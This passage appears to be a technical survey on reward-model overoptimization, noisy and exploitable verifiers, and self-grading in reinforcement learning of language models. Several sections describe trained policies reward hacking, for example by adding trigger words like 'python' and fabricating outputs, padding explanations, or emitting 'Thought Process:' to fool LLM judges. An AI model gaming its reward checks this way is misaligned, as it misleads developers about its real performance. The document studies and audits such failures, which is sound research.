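The term with *M* comes from counting answers. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* answers, of which on average at most 2*pM* suit the prompt. If gold scores follow a normal distribution, the best of *m* answers is on average at most σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean. The term with *K* limits how much any policy can gain by moving a given distance, and it matches the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Once *K* exceeds roughly log(*pM*), more optimization can't help, because the data contain no more information about which answers are better.

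The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. As predicted, the peak gold score rose almost linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%.

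The same pattern appeared when random noise changed a third of the labels, and when the researchers reweighted the answers by their scores instead of picking one. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fit almost as well as its square root, explaining 99.0% of the variation rather than 99.2%. Tests on the two larger models favored the square root. The result is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the proposed explanation of it. The theory assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside them, but a trained reward model generalizes, and this experiment relied on that by using new prompts. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold scorer to find each peak, so a developer without one needs another way to tell when to stop.

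### Best-of-K on real questions

Questions with answer keys can be used to test whether these declines also occur when the measure is correctness rather than another model's score. PPE includes sets of 32 answers, each set generated by one language model for one question. Frick and colleagues used these sets to plot how often the answer a reward model scored highest was correct as the sample grew from 1 to 32 answers. They call these plots best-of-K curves, using K instead of N for the sample size.

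The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the five subjects. "Peak" is the highest value on the curve, and "end" is the value with all 32 answers.

| Reward model | Gemma 2 9B answers: peak | End | Claude 3 Haiku answers: peak | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 70.2 | 68.1 | 63.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 65.3 | 62.9 | 62.0 | 59.2 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 64.1 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 48.5 |
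| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 63.0 | 58.8 | 56.5 | 46.2 |
| Verbosity baseline | 50.8 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 35.5 |

Every reward model did worse with 32 answers than at its peak. Noise explains some of each drop, because the peak is by definition the highest point on a slightly noisy curve. But noise can't explain the drops of 10 points for InternLM2-7B and 8 for Nemotron on Claude 3 Haiku's answers. The same two models dropped only 4 and 2 points on Gemma's answers, so a sample size that is safe for one policy may be too large for another.

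The declines were most common on the short Python programs, where many of the reward models did worse as K grew. Some ranked programs poorly to begin with. InternLM2-7B ranked only 44% of the code pairs correctly, and any rate below 50% makes choosing between two answers worse than picking one at random. If half the programs are correct, the two-answer formula above gives a loss of 3 points. Other reward models rank most pairs correctly but, as in the opening example, give their highest scores to a few wrong answers that appear only in larger samples.

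Benchmark accuracy is still a useful guide to best-of-N performance overall. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which was trained on example answers but not on preferences. The questions came from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code, factual recall, instructions and general reasoning. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. Scores on its factuality domain were the best single predictor, and scores on its math domain predicted results on math and code especially well.

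The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were correct so often that the choice of reward model made little difference. The correlation also comes from comparing a wide range of reward models, so it is less useful for choosing between good ones. The researchers published individual results for a smaller group of closely related models. Among the eight that scored between 55 and 69 on RewardBench 2, the correlation between that score and best-of-16 performance is only about 0.35.

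### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

Choosing among a policy's answers doesn't change the policy, so Frick and colleagues tested whether training with a more accurate reward model produces a better one. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model. They took 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena users, and sampled 16 answers to each. Each reward model ranked the answers, and its top-scoring answer became the chosen answer in a preference pair. The rejected answer came from a random position in the ranking, which was the same for all nine reward models. They then trained one copy on each set of pairs using direct preference optimization.

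Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing answers from these policies and three unaltered Llama models, without knowing which model had written each answer. The table shows the resulting Arena scores alongside the reward models' average accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs.

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on correctness (%) | Arena score of the trained policy |
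| --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61 | 1189 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61 | 1172 |

The most accurate reward model produced the best policy, which scored 38 points above the starting model. This lead means users would prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, but each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so training probably had no real effect on those four.

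Below the top row, accuracy is a weak predictor of the policy's score. InternLM2-20B was more accurate than InternLM2-7B, yet its policy finished 31 points lower. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.6 for all nine reward models and about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B. Agreement with human votes was a better predictor, as expected, since the outcome was also measured by human votes. PPE's best overall measure reached a correlation of 0.77. But with only nine policies, that figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers picked the best measure after comparing many.

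A reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts predicted the outcome of training better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the results. However, all nine reward models had scored well on it, and such a narrow range of scores makes a correlation hard to detect.

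This experiment was a mild test of overoptimization. All the answers came from the starting model, so no policy could learn new ways to get high scores from its reward model.

### When better scorers train worse policies

Malik and colleagues ran the more demanding test with 17 reward models. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT against each one using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model being trained, called the policy, repeatedly writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The last column gives the trained policy's average score over nine benchmarks. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1, and a version trained on similar preference data with direct preference optimization scored 60.3.

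| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine built on Tulu models, with Tulu preference data | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones built on Tulu, for comparison | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with only Skywork preference data | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

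In this setup, the first nine reward models differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them showed no visible difference. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on the benchmark. A very poor reward model did damage the policy, so a benchmark can help rule out bad candidates.

The flat results may hide some differences between reward models. The researchers reported each run's best checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training, over a variety of settings. This leaves out any decline after the peak, when a weaker reward model would do most of its harm. A developer who can't measure true quality during training can't choose the best checkpoint as reliably. The policy and training prompts may also have limited scores to about 60, whichever reward model was used.

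The three reward models in the last row of the table, all built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the highest benchmark scores and chose the best answers from samples of 16. But the policies trained with them improved by at most 2.3 points, and one gained only 0.4. The result was similar with a weaker KL penalty. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model and its policy should share a lineage. In this case the two lineages belonged to the same model family, since Tulu and Llama Instruct both start from the Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training.

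The study doesn't establish why this happens, but the Llama-based reward models can't have failed merely because they misjudged the starting policy's answers. PPO started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same model that wrote the answers for the study's best-of-16 test, and the Llama-based reward models were better than the others at picking from those answers. Either the problem arises later in training, as the policy moves toward answers that a sample of 16 rarely contains, or it involves something other than how the reward models rank answers.

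The same mismatch appeared on RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench, so it isn't specific to one benchmark. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model, instead of downloading that reward model and training against it.

### Reward variance

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that these gaps can be too small for a policy to learn anything in a reasonable time. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores for the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers.

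Suppose a policy writes a correct and an incorrect answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both have perfect pairwise accuracy. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more probable in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average score, which is 0.5 under both reward models. The correct answer exceeds that average by 0.4 under the first model and by 0.01 under the second, so the second model's training signal is 40 times weaker. The reward variance is 0.16 for the first model and 0.0001 for the second.

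Razin and colleagues prove that this slowness persists. A small gradient at the start would matter little if it grew quickly, but they show that low variance also prevents rapid growth. The time needed to improve the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus makes this minimum time 10 times as long. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

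A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model trains it arbitrarily slowly and some almost completely inaccurate one trains it fast. The accurate one is slow because it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one gives a high score to one very good answer and may rank all the others backward. With 100 possible answers, it would order only 99 of 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%, and still train the policy to write the good one. In the opening example, by contrast, nearly every pair was in the right order but the top answer was wrong. The proof covers a simplified policy that can adjust each answer's probability separately, which a real language model can't do.

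To test the theory, the researchers trained a small language model, Pythia 2.8B, with ArmoRM as the gold scorer. They built five reward models from different mixtures of preference pairs, some containing the policy's own answers and others containing answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also made an artificial reward model by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the five reward models, the artificial model and the gold scorer, all rescaled to a common range.

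| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold scores, compressed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

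Training on the compressed scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. It correlated most strongly with the average of variance and accuracy, at 0.94.

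The negative figure comes from a handful of runs and depends partly on including the artificial model, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy determines whether a policy moves in a useful direction, at a speed set largely by variance. Accuracy also mattered more as training continued. With a learned reward model, the gold score leveled off sooner and could then fall. Accurate reward models reached a given gold score with less movement away from the starting policy.

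In a further experiment with four public reward models, only the first condition held for the least accurate, RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest increase in its own score but not the largest increase in the gold score. The best reward model also varied by policy, as the theory predicts, because the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score can't capture this variation.

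Low reward variance may have caused the poor results with Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, but the study did not test this. It would explain why a policy barely improved, but not why one got worse while its reward kept rising.

### Equal accuracy, different outcomes

*R-Align* (2026) documents a case of that second kind. Two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Each was then used to train the same Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions, and reward climbed steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but with RRM-32B, the larger reward model, the policy's average on those tests collapsed. A developer could not have foreseen this difference from the benchmark scores or detected it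 from the reward curves during training.

A larger reward model helped in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model against reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length stayed much more stable and accuracy on AIME 2025 was about 3% higher, though code results differed by less than 1%. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores were generally better, but susceptibility to exploits such as longer answers mattered more for the final policy.

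One response is to weight errors by the harm they do. Ordinary accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, although swapping two answers that the policy almost never writes has little effect on training, while overrating an answer it writes often can have a large effect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors are harmless or even speed up learning, and proposes accuracy measures that account for this. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the new measures usually predicted a trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did. In some cases the correlation was still weak, so a short trial run with the intended policy, scored against checked answers, remains the more dependable test.

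## Random errors and errors a model can learn to exploit

In an October 2026 survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends mainly on whether the policy can find and reproduce the answers that a verifier wrongly accepts. Some studies find that a language model learns almost normally when 30% or 40% of its rewards are wrong, while others, which concern a different kind of error, find that a verifier with few errors at the start of training can ruin the model.

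### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0. It wrongly accepts a share *a* of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share *b* of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 1 − *b* on average, and an incorrect one earns *a*. If the policy answers correctly a share *p* of the time, its average reward is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + Jp, where J = 1 − a − b

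Training compares each answer's reward with this average. A correct answer exceeds it by J(1 − p), and an incorrect one falls short of it by Jp. With a perfect verifier, these differences would be 1 − p and p. The errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J, which statisticians call Youden's index.

Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, so J is 0.7, and the policy is right 40% of the time. Correct answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.2, so the average across all answers is 0.48. The differences from this average are +0.42 for correct answers and −0.28 for incorrect ones, compared with +0.6 and −0.4 under a perfect verifier.

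When J is zero, the verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, so training favors neither. When J is negative, it accepts incorrect answers at a higher rate, so training makes them more common. J doesn't depend on how hard the problems are. The verifier described earlier, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, has a J of 0.85 even on problems so hard that 73% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

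*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what this implies for a whole training run with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This common algorithm samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. In the paper's model, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect verifier, but a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps.

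The result holds only if the chance of an error depends on whether an answer is correct and on nothing else about it. Every incorrect answer must be equally likely to be accepted, so that the policy can raise its reward only by being right more often. The result also assumes training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull toward the starting model, so a weaker reward signal lowers final accuracy.

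To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, randomly changing the test results at fixed rates. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

| False positives (%) | False negatives (%) | J | Problems solved after training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 70 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
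| 50 | 50 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 60 | 50 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

With J at 0.7, the policy gained 5.8 points instead of 8.0, close to the 70% the formula suggests. The runs stopped after two passes through the problems, so they can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, possibly because rewards are divided by their standard deviation. On a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, a verifier with only false negatives gives almost every answer a zero, so the standard deviation is small and the few accepted answers count heavily. The gap in average reward between correct and incorrect answers is 1.55 standard deviations with a false negative rate of 70%, compared with 0.68 with a false positive rate of 70%.

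The collapse at J = −0.1 is larger than expected for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the policy got worse, it wrote longer answers that exceeded the length limit and automatically received zero, which would have pushed J even lower.

### Training with flipped rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for every answer to randomly chosen questions. With 40% of questions reversed, J is only 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, it failed to learn. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed at 30%, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

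Another experiment helps explain why Qwen did so well. Lv and colleagues rewarded it for using phrases from a list of 40, such as "first, I need to" and "let me check", whether or not its answers were correct. Its score on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, then fell because the model kept rechecking its work until it reached its output limit. Since Qwen could gain 65 points without any information about correctness, its score on this benchmark is a weak test of how accurate a reward needs to be.

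Gupta and Joshi describe a related dispute over why random rewards can improve a model. In one study, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but they did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Some researchers attribute Qwen's gain to a training rule that amplifies the model's existing tendencies. Others attribute it to memorized test questions, because Qwen could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. The dispute is unresolved, but Llama's results are probably a better guide to how random rewards affect a policy that has to learn something new.

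Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, avoided mathematics for this reason and trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. Each program's reward was the share of its three tests that it passed. In the main experiment, the researchers sometimes reversed every test result for a group of answers. Without noise, the average validation reward late in training was 0.890. It stayed within 1 point of that at the tested noise rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%.

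These results support a weaker claim than the title suggests. With only 90 validation problems, the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues say their figures don't establish a general threshold. They also trained Qwen3 8B on graduate-level science questions, where it peaked at 0.600 without noise and 0.603 with 30% noise, but they ran each setting only once.

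Reversing the rewards of a whole group is a mild form of noise. It negates every advantage (an answer's reward relative to its group), so with a noise rate *q*, the average advantage is 1 − 2*q* times the correct one. If all the answers in a group are correct, a reversal gives them all zero reward, and the policy learns nothing from them. Reversing the rewards of single answers can make equally correct answers receive different rewards. In a group of eight correct answers, a 10% noise rate reverses at least one 57% of the time, and training then pushes the policy away from a correct answer.

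Such pushes cancel on average but make training less steady. In Plesner and colleagues' runs at 10% noise, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.864 with single answers reversed. Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they expected errors on single answers to merely slow training. The comparison casts doubt on that reasoning, though it includes only two runs with single answers reversed.

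A developer who knows *a* and *b* can correct for random errors by replacing each reward *r* with

(r − a) / J

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, an accepted answer gets 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29, so correct answers average 1 and incorrect ones average 0. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses a correction of this kind and shows that it gives an unbiased gradient for a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the error rates are the same on every prompt, the correction only makes the training steps larger. Subtracting *a* has no effect because training already subtracts the average reward, and dividing by J increases the step size.

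Corrections of this kind can't repair errors that favor particular wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers built a faulty answer key from a model's own mistakes, so that training rewarded the wrong answers the model already tended to give. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all the replacement answers came from the model's mistakes. A correction failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. But the model could not spread these errors to new questions, so the damage grew with the number of bad labels and did not compound.

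### Errors that the policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted errors that depend on what an answer contains. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the true answer. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved on a single attempt.

| How the verifier errs | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
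| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use one common formula layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

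Training with a verifier that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while training with one that accepted any answer containing "python" nearly eliminated correct answers. The policy learned to write something resembling a program and then make up its output. In the "Certainly" run, the policy put that word in front of working that was mostly sound.

Suppose, for example, that 20 of a policy's 100 answers are correct, and the verifier also accepts every answer that contains a certain word. Ten answers contain it, and all ten are wrong. The false-positive rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, so J is 0.875. Random errors at this rate would slow training only slightly. But here, answers with the word always get the reward, while the other 90 get it only 22% of the time. Adding a word is also much easier to learn than doing the sums. As the word spreads, the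 false-positive rate rises toward 100% and J falls toward zero. If answers with the word are still always wrong, accuracy falls toward zero too.

Now suppose four of the ten answers with the word are correct, along with 16 of the other 90. Training still makes the word more common, but it now moves the policy toward answers that are correct 40% of the time. Accuracy rises, then stops improving once the verifier accepts every answer.

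Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under a perfect verifier, of the answers that contain the trigger. In the example, it is roughly −0.5 when all ten answers are wrong and +0.5 when four are correct. They then trained OLMo against 51 verifiers, each of which accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. These four runs show the main patterns:

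| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers at the start (%) | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 0.89 |

When the trigger was "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions without answering. "Let me verify" had an equally bad conditional advantage but was rarer, and the policy learned to solve the problems without it. Correct answers also earn the full reward, so once the policy is usually right, using a rare trigger earns no extra reward. Phrases associated with correct answers spread even if they are rare at first, because training reinforces the correct answers that contain them.

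Reachability also explains several results that an error rate would not predict. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty verifier did it no harm. When the verifier accepted "python" only half the time, the policy stopped exploiting the error, presumably because correct answers earned more reward. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true value was worse than accepting them on both sides, especially for OLMo, even though the one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error pushed the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

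False negatives that depend on a feature of the answer usually did less harm, because the policy could learn to avoid that feature. When the verifier rejected everything written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can't learn that subject, because no change of style will earn a reward.

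Using a correct verifier on one step in every ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer and had no further effect, so the policy learned only from the correct one.

### Typical errors of each kind of verifier

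Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced the errors they studied, so the practical question is which real verifiers make similar ones. Gupta and Joshi collected the rates below from different studies.

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Incorrect answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| LLM judge, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model with a cutoff | 39.2% | 2.0% |

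On MATH-500, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge. Rule-based checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten, mathematically identical answers. Policies can usually learn the expected format, so these errors tend to delay training, though they can also lower final accuracy. A few rules accept wrong answers. For example, one checker allowed an error of 1 whenever the true answer was at least 10,000.

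Test suites tend to accept some incorrect programs, because a program can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests don't cover. In 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a language model searching for incorrect repairs found one that passed the tests. Adding tests doesn't necessarily help, since 61.9% of the additional tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the correct repair.

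A policy also won't necessarily exploit a weak test suite. In another study from the survey, gaps in the tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate tests barely changed and the false positives didn't spread over 800 steps.

Preference-trained scorers don't accept or reject answers unless a developer sets a cutoff, and the balance between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones depends on that cutoff. AceMath's 2.0% error rate probably underestimates the rate during training, because the wrong answers used to measure it contained planted errors instead of natural ones. A policy can exploit known biases toward length, confidence and invented detail.

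Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions separately with three reward models, which agreed with human choices 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies' answers to 200 prompts. For the policy trained with the 85% model, the win rate exceeded the loss rate by only 4 percentage points against the policy trained with the 75% model, but by 25 points against the one trained with the 65% model. The least accurate reward model also gave much less varied scores, which can slow training by itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

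LLM judges err mostly by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that answers consisting only of a single symbol or an empty opening such as "Thought Process:" fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. Newer judges may do better, but larger ones were not consistently harder to fool. In one training run against a vulnerable judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

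In one study, training a judge to reject the text that fooled it prevented such collapses, but a new search still found text that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Using a judge instead of a strict rule can therefore replace fairly harmless errors with dangerous ones.

Error rates also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. If the judge accepted every correct answer from both models, J would fall from 0.68 to 0.17.

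### Auditing a verifier before training

Because exploitable errors follow patterns, developers can look for them before training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generates wrong answers of many kinds and records which ones a verifier accepts. A deliberately flawed mathematics checker, which took the first number in the text as the answer, accepted 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance cut it to zero.

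Ray also tested Math-Verify, a widely used checker. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the correct value appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer. Whether these count as errors depends on how strictly a developer defines an answer. A stricter checker accepted none of them but could read fewer formats. A checker that accepts no wrong answers in such a test may still accept kinds of mistakes that the developer didn't think to generate.

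*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used an audit to predict how training would fail. In its task, a set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A 4-billion-parameter policy must explain which features determined the decision. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can check them all and find every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. The true reward is highest when the explanation cites the features that matter and no others.

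The researchers built faulty verifiers and first had them score texts of known quality. They measured selection error, how often a verifier prefers the worse of two texts, with ties counted as half. They also recorded whether each verifier scored texts too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). Then they trained the policy for 150 steps against each verifier. The true reward started at 0.73. Two figures in the last column are from separate runs.

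| Verifier | Selection error (%) | True reward after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Confuses related features | 3 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| LLM judge | 9 | 0.87 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 31 | 0.64 |
| Checks that the cited features include the important ones | 13 | 0.69 |
| Checks that the cited features guarantee the decision | 21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
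| Checks only the words "allow" or "block" | 50 | 0.71 |

The two verifiers that ignored unnecessary features scored answers too highly, and the policy exploited this by citing more features. In one explanation late in training, it cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The verifier that checked for a guaranteed decision gave a score of 0.94 on new examples while the true reward fell to 0.67. With the verifier that read only the decision word, nearly every answer contained the right word, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

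The LLM judge was a useful test of the audit because its scores were too high early in training, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit the judge. The audit showed that the judge ranked explanations well, and the policy trained with it did about as well as those trained with the exact verifier. This was a single run with one judge.

Across the first set of runs, the loss of true reward relative to exact training was roughly

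1.81 × s × u for optimistic verifiers, and 0.77 × s × u for pessimistic ones

where *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of training steps in which the answers to a prompt received different rewards. A short pilot run can estimate *u*. With *s* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.6, the predicted losses are 0.22 and 0.09. A likely reason for the difference is that an optimistic verifier rewards bad behavior that the policy can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly withholds reward from good behavior.

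The researchers fitted this formula after the first runs finished. In a second implementation, its constants changed to 0.57 and 0.18, which would reduce the predicted losses to 0.07 and 0.02. The verifier that checked for a guaranteed decision still lowered the true reward in all ten replication runs, clearly in seven. The audit therefore predicts the type of failure better than its size. It also requires texts whose true ranking is known, which are hardest to get for the tasks where developers rely most on learned judges.

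The measure of quality can hide the damage. In a final test, Arunkumar and colleagues had the trained models explain decisions under real access policies that the models had not seen in training. The model that had learned to pad its explanations earned the highest overall score, because citing nearly every feature was often worthwhile for these decisions. Only a separate count of unnecessary features revealed the padding.

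## Models that grade their own answers

The verifiers in the previous section were separate from the policy. A policy can also supply its own reward by judging its answers, taking a majority vote among them, or using its confidence in an answer as a score. Training on these rewards requires no labelers or answer key, so it can use questions that nobody knows how to answer. But the same model makes the errors in both the answers and the grades, and training changes both kinds of error.

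### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own grades only if the answers it grades highly are better than the ones it writes on average. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, express this difference as a number. Let U(f) be the average quality of the answers that a model *f* writes. For questions with a definite answer, U(f) is the model's accuracy. A grader *g* scores each answer, and a rule *w* turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities for each question add up to one, gives a new distribution, f[w(g)]. The generation-verification gap is

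gap(f, g) = U(f[w(g)]) − U(f)

In a self-grading loop, *f* and *g* are the same model.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and as a grader it accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it accepts 32 correct and 18 wrong, so 64% of the accepted answers are correct and the gap is 24 points. For a question that the model answers correctly a share *p* of the time, the gap under this kind of filter is

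gap = p(1 − p) × J / A

where J is Youden's index from the previous section (here 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5) and A is the share of answers that the grader accepts (also 0.5 here). The gap is zero when J is zero, and also when the model's answers to the question are all correct or all wrong.

A model that is 99% accurate can't have a gap above 1 point, however well it grades. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. In the example, the relative gap is 24/60, or 40%.

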